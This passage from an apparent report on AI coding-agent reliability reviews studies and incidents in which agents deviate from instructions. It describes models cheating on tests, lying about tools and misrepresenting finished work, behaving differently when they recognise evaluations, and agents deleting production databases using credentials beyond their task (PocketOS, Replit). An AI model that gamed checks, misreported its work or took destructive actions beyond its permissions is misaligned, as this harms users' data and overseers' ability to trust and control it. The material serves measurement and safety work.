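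Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, which estimates how long a task an AI system can complete, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting the cheating runs as successes raised METR's estimate about tenfold, to over 270 hours, while discarding them left too little data. METR said none of its figures was a robust measurement.

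These rates come from tasks that invite cheating, so they predict behavior in ordinary work no better than the office experiments do. They do show that an explicit prohibition does not reliably stop current models from cheating.

### Do agents follow rules files?

Most rules engineers write for coding agents cover routine matters, not cheating. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instructions. The most common rules were about code conventions, building the program and how the agent should work. Among files with rules on writing tests, only 4.9% had a rule against weakening a test to make it pass.

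Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared agents' commits (saved changes to a repository) with the instructions in each repository's instruction file. Of the 2,053 instructions they could evaluate, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some. An agent that follows the first five rules someone checks may therefore still ignore the sixth in every relevant commit.

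The split between "always" and "never" may be less sharp than it looks. An instruction with only one relevant commit must fall into one of the two groups, whatever the agent's real tendency. The project's own developers may also ignore some rules, and an agent that copies the surrounding code would ignore them too.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, give a more favourable picture of how well agents follow instructions. They ran four agents on 438 tasks with and without a rules file. When the file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used uv an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. This test is narrower than the one by Voria et al., since an instruction that names a useful command is about the easiest kind to follow.

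Following the file didn't make the agents more successful. Developer-written files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average and model-written files lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Both kinds made agents run more tests and read more code, and model-written files raised the cost by 20% or more.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Claude Code solved 53% of the tasks without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex went from 59% to 57%. With only 17 tasks, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. But Khatri also read the near misses and found that the agents had failed at design and precise coding, which no rules file could have fixed. In one repository, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran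 the suite 2.4 times per run with the file, compared with 3.7 without it. The warning made no difference to whether the agent succeeded, but fewer runs of a slow test suite may be all a team wants from such a rule.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies for AI-written contributions. The agents complied part of the time with policies that add a step, such as disclosure or verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, complied with 37% of disclosure rules and 42% of verification rules. No agent ever complied with policies that require it to refuse the work or hand it over to a person. The samples were small, however, and no successes in 30 runs is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 11.6%.

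Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The harness loads AGENTS.md automatically but not the policy file, so in most of these runs the rule was never in the prompt. This is only part of the explanation, because compliance with the handover rules stayed at 0% in every condition, including those with more prompting.

### More rules and longer sessions

A long list of rules is harder to satisfy even if the rules don't interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed six rules about code style when it got them one at a time. It followed three of them every time and the others 99.2%, 86.8% and 79.4% of the time. If the rules were independent, it would satisfy all six with probability

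1 × 1 × 1 × 0.992 × 0.868 × 0.794 = 0.68.

Rules seem to interfere with one another, at least in older models. *How many instructions can LLMs follow at once?* (2025) introduced the IFScale benchmark to study this problem. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), the best open model followed 88% of its instructions when the prompt contained two and 66% when it contained ten. If compliance with each rule were independent, a model would follow all ten rules in 28% of answers at the 88% rate, and in fewer than 2% at the 66% rate. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions written for agents, with about 12 constraints and 1,700 words each, and also found that performance generally fell as the number of constraints or words rose.

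The older tests counted how many rules a model kept when it had to satisfy all of them in one answer. Two 2026 studies looked instead at the length of the rules file, and their results seem to contradict the older ones. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found no detectable difference in obedience between files of 25 and 500 lines, but measured obedience to only one, deliberately trivial rule. Gloaguen and colleagues found that file length had no significant effect on success. A current model could quite possibly find one rule in 500 lines and still fail to keep thirty rules at once.

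McMillan did find, as an exploratory result, that the agent became less likely to follow the rule as it wrote more functions in a session. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint in the system prompt, then exposed them to adversarial pressure that appealed to a value such as privacy or security. The agents broke the constraint more often over time, and the pressure had a more consistent effect than the number of steps.

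The best-known result on long conversations is about chat. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated users who either stated a whole task at once or revealed it over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when users revealed the task gradually. The models became slightly less capable and much less reliable, so the same conversation could go well one time and badly the next. Models that went wrong early generally didn't recover.

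Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the drop comes from a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, not from a lack of ability. A method that targets this gap made the drop significantly smaller. Under either account, a user who has corrected the agent four times in the billing task might do better to start a new session with one complete request. Nobody has shown that a loss of this size occurs in coding agents, which can learn a good deal by reading the repository.

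### When the instruction is wrong

An obedient agent can leave a bug unfixed when its instructions are mistaken. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 short Python programs with bugs. In one condition, a reviewer's note identified the real bug, and in another, it confidently blamed the wrong part of the code. For example, one program failed because it called a function by a misspelled name, but the note told the model to rewrite a different function. The model did so and left the misspelling in place.

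| Model | Fixed with correct note | Fixed with wrong note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

These differences combine the benefit of a correct note with the harm of a wrong one. The three open models (the last three in the table) did worse with a wrong note than with no note, so wrong notes harmed at least those models.

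When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the same models whether the note had identified the real cause, the models overwhelmingly said it hadn't. The researchers conclude that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway. That is a bit too strong, because only the separate question suggested that the note might be wrong. The models could detect the mistake when asked to look for it, but they may not have noticed it while fixing the program.

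The team then gave the models up to five more wrong notes on the programs that a wrong note had made worse, this time with a failing test. The models were no more likely to resist the later notes than the earlier ones. When the wrong notes stopped and each model tried to repair its own work, progress levelled off after about two attempts, and most of the programs stayed broken. The paper calls this damage irrecoverable, but each stage kept only the programs that had gone badly in the one before, so the hardest cases were concentrated in the last stage. The models also ran with little or no reasoning. More reasoning didn't help, though a limit of 5,000 tokens per reply may explain this, since several models used it up before writing any code.

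A rules file can also cause mistakes. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices, even though the code contradicted it. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

The agents did as they were told, so none of these failures is a deviation. Training or prompting an agent to obey more strictly would prevent some deviations but make this problem worse. In ImpossibleBench, an agent that takes "pass all tests" literally will break the specification. The prompts that worked in both settings told the agent what to do when its instructions disagree with the evidence. For the billing agent, the rules file could say that the specification outranks the tests and that the agent should stop and report any conflict. Asking for a report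 is probably safer than telling the agent to use its own judgement, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that encouraging independence made unsanctioned behaviour more common.

### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent that usually succeeds can still be unreliable over a week's work. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. At 95% per run, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The same formula applies to the steps within a run. If each step goes right 99.9% of the time and any error makes the run fail, a run of a thousand steps has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of success.

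Both figures assume that failures are independent, but failures tend to cluster. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer, running it ten times on each task. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. If every task had been equally hard, solving 36% of them ten times in a row would have required a success rate of about 90% per run, and at that rate the agent would have solved practically every task at least once. It never solved about 22% of them, so the tasks must have differed a great deal in difficulty. Most of the tasks in Khatri's experiment likewise had the same result, pass or fail, on all three repeats.

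The chance that n runs of the same task all succeed is the average of pᵤⁿ over the tasks u, as with the restricted items in Tian and colleagues' study, and it is never lower than the simple formula's answer. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 95%, and the chance that eight runs of the same task all succeed is (1 + 0.9⁸)/2 = 72%. If it always succeeded on 95% of tasks and always failed on the others, that chance would be 95%. Clustering doesn't help a team that gives the agent eight different tasks, each picked at random. The chance that all eight succeed is still 66%.

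When failures cluster, repeating a task a few times shows which group it belongs to, but only for the agent tested. Khatri found that 6 of the 15 tasks both agents attempted had mixed results for one agent but not the other.

Self-correction improves an agent's chance of completing a long run without doing harm. If the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, the rate of harmful errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and the chance of completing a thousand steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. Agents catch many errors by running tests. The benefit is smaller when an error can't be undone, as with a deleted database, or when it makes later errors more likely, as Laban and Hayashi saw in conversations. In ImpossibleBench, extra attempts let agents correct honest mistakes but also led to more violations.

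*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between consistency across runs in the outcome, the path the agent takes and the cost. Engineers who care whether an agent follows rules need to look at the path, because two runs can produce the same working program even if only one of them edited a file that was off limits.

An agent can also be consistent without being obedient. In the study by Voria et al., agents never followed 37% of the instructions. Violations of such rules are the easiest to predict, because a few runs that check each rule separately will usually expose them. The same check will almost always miss a violation that occurs once in a hundred runs.

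## Forecasting how often deviations will occur

Tests can't show how often an agent will deviate in ordinary work if their tasks invite violations or their scenarios were tuned until a failure appeared (the problem of circular analysis). Estimating that rate requires testing the model on a representative sample of ordinary work, which AI companies have in their records of past conversations.

### Replaying real conversations

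Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses such records to forecast a new model's behaviour. The method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and discard what came after.
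2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of these responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle on a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

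Many safety tests have no equivalent of the fifth step. For example, a developer who reports that a model failed on 12% of a set of hard prompts hasn't made a prediction that can be checked against later events.

The team applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, after removing identifying details. They left out enterprise accounts and Codex, so this part of the study is about chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. In *calculator hacking*, for example, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

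### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the right direction in 12 of 13 (92%). Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). This comparison covers only disallowed content. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any of the prompts, so the test gave no direction. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to 9 of 10 for the simulation against 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

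Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on the average score the team had chosen in advance (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better).

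These are some of the rates, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools shows that the method can be useful, because the rate tripled and nobody could have predicted that from the previous model's record. But the forecast for calculator hacking was badly wrong. Anyone relying on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved, and the rate then tripled.

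Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is somewhat reassuring, since large changes matter most. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer still has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but last year's rates would probably correlate well with this year's too, because common behaviours mostly stay common.

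The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team later found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. It reported the correction even though this weakened its result, which is a reason to trust its other figures.

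### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the software in the simulation differs from the software in the real product. To separate the two, the team had GPT-5.4 respond again to prefixes from its own real conversations. Apart from random variation, any gap between the simulated and real rates then had to come from the software. Software differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the cause was its program for generating responses, which differed from the one in ChatGPT and which it has since fixed. This fits Hodgson's finding that text added by the Claude Code harness changed how the same model behaved.

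Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, and often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was updating system prompts at the time. In the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI warns that results from replayed traffic apply to a particular point in time. A team that measures its agent's rate in March may therefore find a different rate in May with the same model.

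### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better because it has noticed the test, forecasts based on that test will underestimate how often it deviates. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each transcript as real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for misbehaviour) and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

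| | Real chats | Simulated chats | Alignment tests | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says "test" | 5.4% | 5.1% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 29% |

Simulated chats were much closer to real ones than the ordinary tests were. This is probably the method's clearest success.

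The figures near 100% may overstate how often models think about being tested while they work, because the separate copy had the whole transcript and was asked directly. It mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The CheatBench results also showed that suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. Still, a current model could very likely identify ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks as tests, and nobody knows how much this changes the results.

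The problem seems to be getting worse. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its tests of Astra less informative as a result. Astra's system card also reports that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. This could affect Deployment Simulation, because some of its graders read the chain of thought. For example, a grader tells a fabricated fact from an honest mistake by looking for signs in the reasoning that the model knew its claim was false.

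### Replaying coding work

An agent's run is harder to replay than a chat. An unreleased model that repeats a real task on live systems can do real damage, and the repository, servers and web pages have usually changed since the original run.

To get around this, Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the results of the agent's tool calls. They used roughly 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and replayed them with GPT-5.5 before its release. The model that simulated the tools had four aids:

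- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands that needed no network
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, a third model compared two endings of the same run, one real and one simulated, and picked the one it thought was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is no better than guessing.

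A simulation can look realistic and still produce an inaccurate forecast, because the realism test covers typical runs, while deviations are rare and may depend on unusual events. Suppose an agent only works around a restriction after a particular permission error, and the simulator never produces that error. Nearly every simulated run would look real, but the forecast would be far too low. Similarly, in the chat study, GPT-5.2 found simulated chats about as natural as real ones, but the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. The aids are also least useful on runs where the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is where a forecast would be most valuable.

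The team came closer to testing accuracy by replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself. The simulated rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, with differences that OpenAI described as "just about, within error bars". This supports the simulation of the tools but doesn't test a forecast for a new model. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour once employees were using it.

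Developers also publish rates from stress tests, which can give a different impression. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models difficult or impossible tasks, without the usual safeguards, and checked whether they went beyond the target they were authorized to act on. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The simulation suggests that the problem halved, but an engineer who saw only the stress test might think it had gone away. The simulation is a better guide to how often to expect trouble, though OpenAI's employees may use agents differently from people at other companies.

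An ordinary team could run a small version of this method. The team behind the billing agent could save 200 points from past runs where a test had just failed, ask the new model for its next action at each one, and count how many of those actions would edit a test. The harness would not carry out the actions, so the team would not need to simulate any tools. This would miss deviations that develop over several steps, and nobody has tested how well such counts predict later behaviour. But it requires few resources and uses the team's own work instead of someone else's benchmark.

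### Forecasts from public conversations

People outside the AI companies can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

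In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the errors in these forecasts were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. WildChat conversations did elicit calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, so old conversations can reveal a new model's quirks. But public chat data isn't reliable enough for forecasting how coding agents will behave.

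### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a team runs its agent 1,000 times and sees no violations. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%.

At that rate, the next 10,000 runs would contain about 30 violations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the clean record isn't enough to show that. The same shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, works for any large number of runs. A team that wants to claim fewer than one violation in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 clean runs.

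The calculation assumes the test runs are a fair sample of future work, and repeated runs of the same few tasks are not. Suppose the agent breaks a rule half the time on one task in ten and never on the others, so its overall rate is 5%. A team picks 20 tasks at random and runs each 50 times. The chance that none of the 20 is risky is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In that case the team would see 1,000 clean runs and conclude the rate is below 0.3%. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

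Deployment Simulation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

An audit is unlikely to notice a new kind of misbehaviour until it has occurred several times. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, so they could rule out only new behaviours with rates above roughly 0.003%. They found no new behaviours in GPT-5.4. The evidence that the audit works is thin because it consists of one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release if the team had been running it then.

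### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Researchers have to extrapolate to estimate the rate of something they have never seen. A prompt that has produced only good responses so far may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, p. Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so they try to predict how far the highest p will rise as the number of prompts grows.

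They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. A branch of statistics that deals with extreme values suggests that the highest scores should go up by about the same amount each time the number of prompts is multiplied by ten. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it.

For example, suppose a team tests 1,000 prompts. The prompt at the boundary of the top 1% produces a violation with probability p = 0.1%, and the one at the boundary of the top 0.1% does so with p = 1%. Between these points, −log p (using natural logarithms) falls by a factor of 1.5, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer, it will be about 2.05 at the level of one prompt in 100,000. The team would therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a violation about 13%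 of the time, even though no prompt it tested did so more than a few percent of the time.

The main experiments used prompts asking how to make dangerous substances. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, it was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten riskiest.

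In an experiment closer to an engineer's concerns, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. On questions where no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The improvement is small, and Jones and colleagues note that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

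A forecast that depends on ten values can also change a lot with a different test set. The method assumes that future prompts will be of the same kind as the tested ones, and the experiments extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many prompts. The number of runs needed would be a serious obstacle for agents. Estimating a small probability takes many attempts at each prompt, and 100 runs in each of 1,000 situations would be 100,000 runs.

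Two newer methods are meant to reduce the number of attempts needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that changes the activations inside a model to make it unsafe, samples from the unsafe version, and corrects for the difference between the two. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those replies. The estimate for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. With ordinary sampling, an engineer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply. Most engineers can't use this method on a closed model because they can't change its activations.

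Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behavior using only the model's responses. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the extreme case has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. At each stage they generate new prompts similar to the ones that passed the previous stage, and as few as 200 attempts can be enough. But they build the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and warn that the results don't estimate how often something happens in real use. So far they have applied the method only to responses that are too long or repetitive.

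### Forecasting within a single run

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict during a run whether it will go wrong. They treat the run as an *absorbing Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, in which at least one state is impossible to leave.

A simple chain for the billing agent might look like this. Each time the test for 30 February fails, there is a 10% chance that the agent edits the test, which is a violation, a 30% chance that it finishes by reporting the problem, and a 60% chance that it tries something else and the test fails again. The chance of an eventual violation is

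0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6² × 0.1 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 25%.

The chance of a violation within the first three steps is 19.6%. A better way to stop would reduce the eventual chance of a violation even if the agent were just as likely to edit the test at each step. If it finished 50% of the time and continued 40% of the time at each step, the eventual chance would fall to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. For a chain with several unfinished states, the same calculation is (I − Q)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, Q contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and R contains the probabilities of moving from an unfinished state to a final one.

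SafetyDrift's chain has five states, from "safe" to "violated". Software assigns the state based on the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. For example, reading sensitive data makes the state at least "mild", and an irreversible network action after that makes it "violated". Because the chain has no state for finishing the task, it gives every agent a 100% chance of an eventual violation. Real agents stop, so this figure can't be used to predict their violations. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge this and instead use the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

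The probabilities come from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, with 72 of the runs kept for testing. In communication tasks, an agent in the "mild" state had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any state. On the test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

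SafetyDrift's results are much better than those of Raghav's probe, which lost much of its accuracy just one call before a disclosure, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Raghav compared calls from the same scenario, while SafetyDrift's test mixed very different tasks. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 4 of the 90 administration runs and 2 of the 67 debugging runs. Flagging every communication and data-handling run at the start would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. That is about as good as the monitor, which was also given the type of task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the type of task matters, but weak evidence that the monitor can predict which runs of a given task will go wrong.

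The labels are also based on a broad definition of a violation. The software counts any email sent after the agent has read sensitive data, even if the agent removed the private details first and the user had asked for the email. Some of the communication runs may therefore have involved no deviation.

The chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, but a statistical test rejected this assumption. Including the previous state improved predictions of the next state from 75.3% to 81.6%, although it didn't change the monitor's results. The agent's history could matter more in coding. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, a correct decision about one item made a later violation more likely, and SafetyDrift's states would not record that decision. The debugging runs also contained only two violations, too few to show which steps in a coding task usually come before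 one.

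## Reports of agents that departed from instructions in real use

Even a very large replay of past conversations can miss the rarest failures. When such a failure affects a company, someone may post about it, and the post may reach the news. Many engineers hear about the most damaging deviations this way. These reports describe real systems with real data, unlike most experiments, but they often depend on the account of one person who has something at stake.

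### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The fullest account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. By his account, events went as follows:

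1. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into login credentials that didn't match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a key that lets software give Railway commands. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
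4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on.
5. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

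Crane says the agent was working under both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. When he asked it to explain itself, it quoted what seem to be two of them. One said never to guess, and the other said never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked. Git is a tool that records versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the second rule didn't literally cover the deletion, though its purpose plainly did. The agent deviated more clearly by doing more than the user asked. It also wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging. It may have made up that explanation afterwards, but if it's true, the agent both overstepped its task and got a fact wrong.

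A reasonable engineer would have expected the agent to report the credential problem, or at worst to break something in staging. Someone who knew how often Qu and colleagues saw overeager actions might have allowed for some overreach, but nobody could have predicted this chain of events. Crane also didn't know that the token could delete production volumes, and he writes that he would never have stored it if he had. Even if he had understood the agent's behaviour perfectly, he wouldn't have known how much damage it could do.

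Several ordinary safeguards were missing. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the command. A delay before deletion took effect, or a recent backup on separate storage that Crane could reach, would have made the mistake much less damaging.

### What others confirmed

Railway published its own account a few days later. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway deleted the volume immediately. On other points his account differs from Crane's:

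| Point | Crane, during the outage | Abdelwahab, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every Railway token has full powers | This token covered the whole account, but narrower kinds existed |
| Backups | On the deleted volume, so lost with it | Railway also kept copies off-site |
| Data | Months of records missing | All recovered |

Both men had reasons to put the blame elsewhere. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create. The narrower tokens he describes limit access to one workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of operation, so part of Crane's complaint is still valid. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, asks why Crane was storing the token in his code at all.

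The evidence that Railway recovered the data is good. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Crane had publicly attacked Railway two days earlier, so he had little reason to exaggerate on its behalf. But Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months of data, and Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* treats those months as permanently lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists significant data loss. These accounts fit Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

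Reports also differ on what the task was. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". If so, the user had asked for some kind of deletion, and the main problem was a misunderstood instruction. In his post, Crane mentions no such command and quotes output from the agent stating that he never asked it to delete anything. His version is more credible because he was there, but nobody outside PocketOS has confirmed it.

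Railway could confirm what reached its servers, but not what was in the agent's prompt. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, The Verge warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. How the deletion worked is therefore the best-confirmed part of the story. The task, the rules and the agent's reasoning matter more for predicting the next case, but the information about them comes mostly from Crane's own account.

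### Three other deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, an online coding service. *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, an article in the Japanese outlet @IT, reports that the agent erased a production database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed, and destroyed more than 1,200 records. Lemkin had told it 11 times not to make changes. The agent reasoned that recreating the tables was the "cleanest fix".

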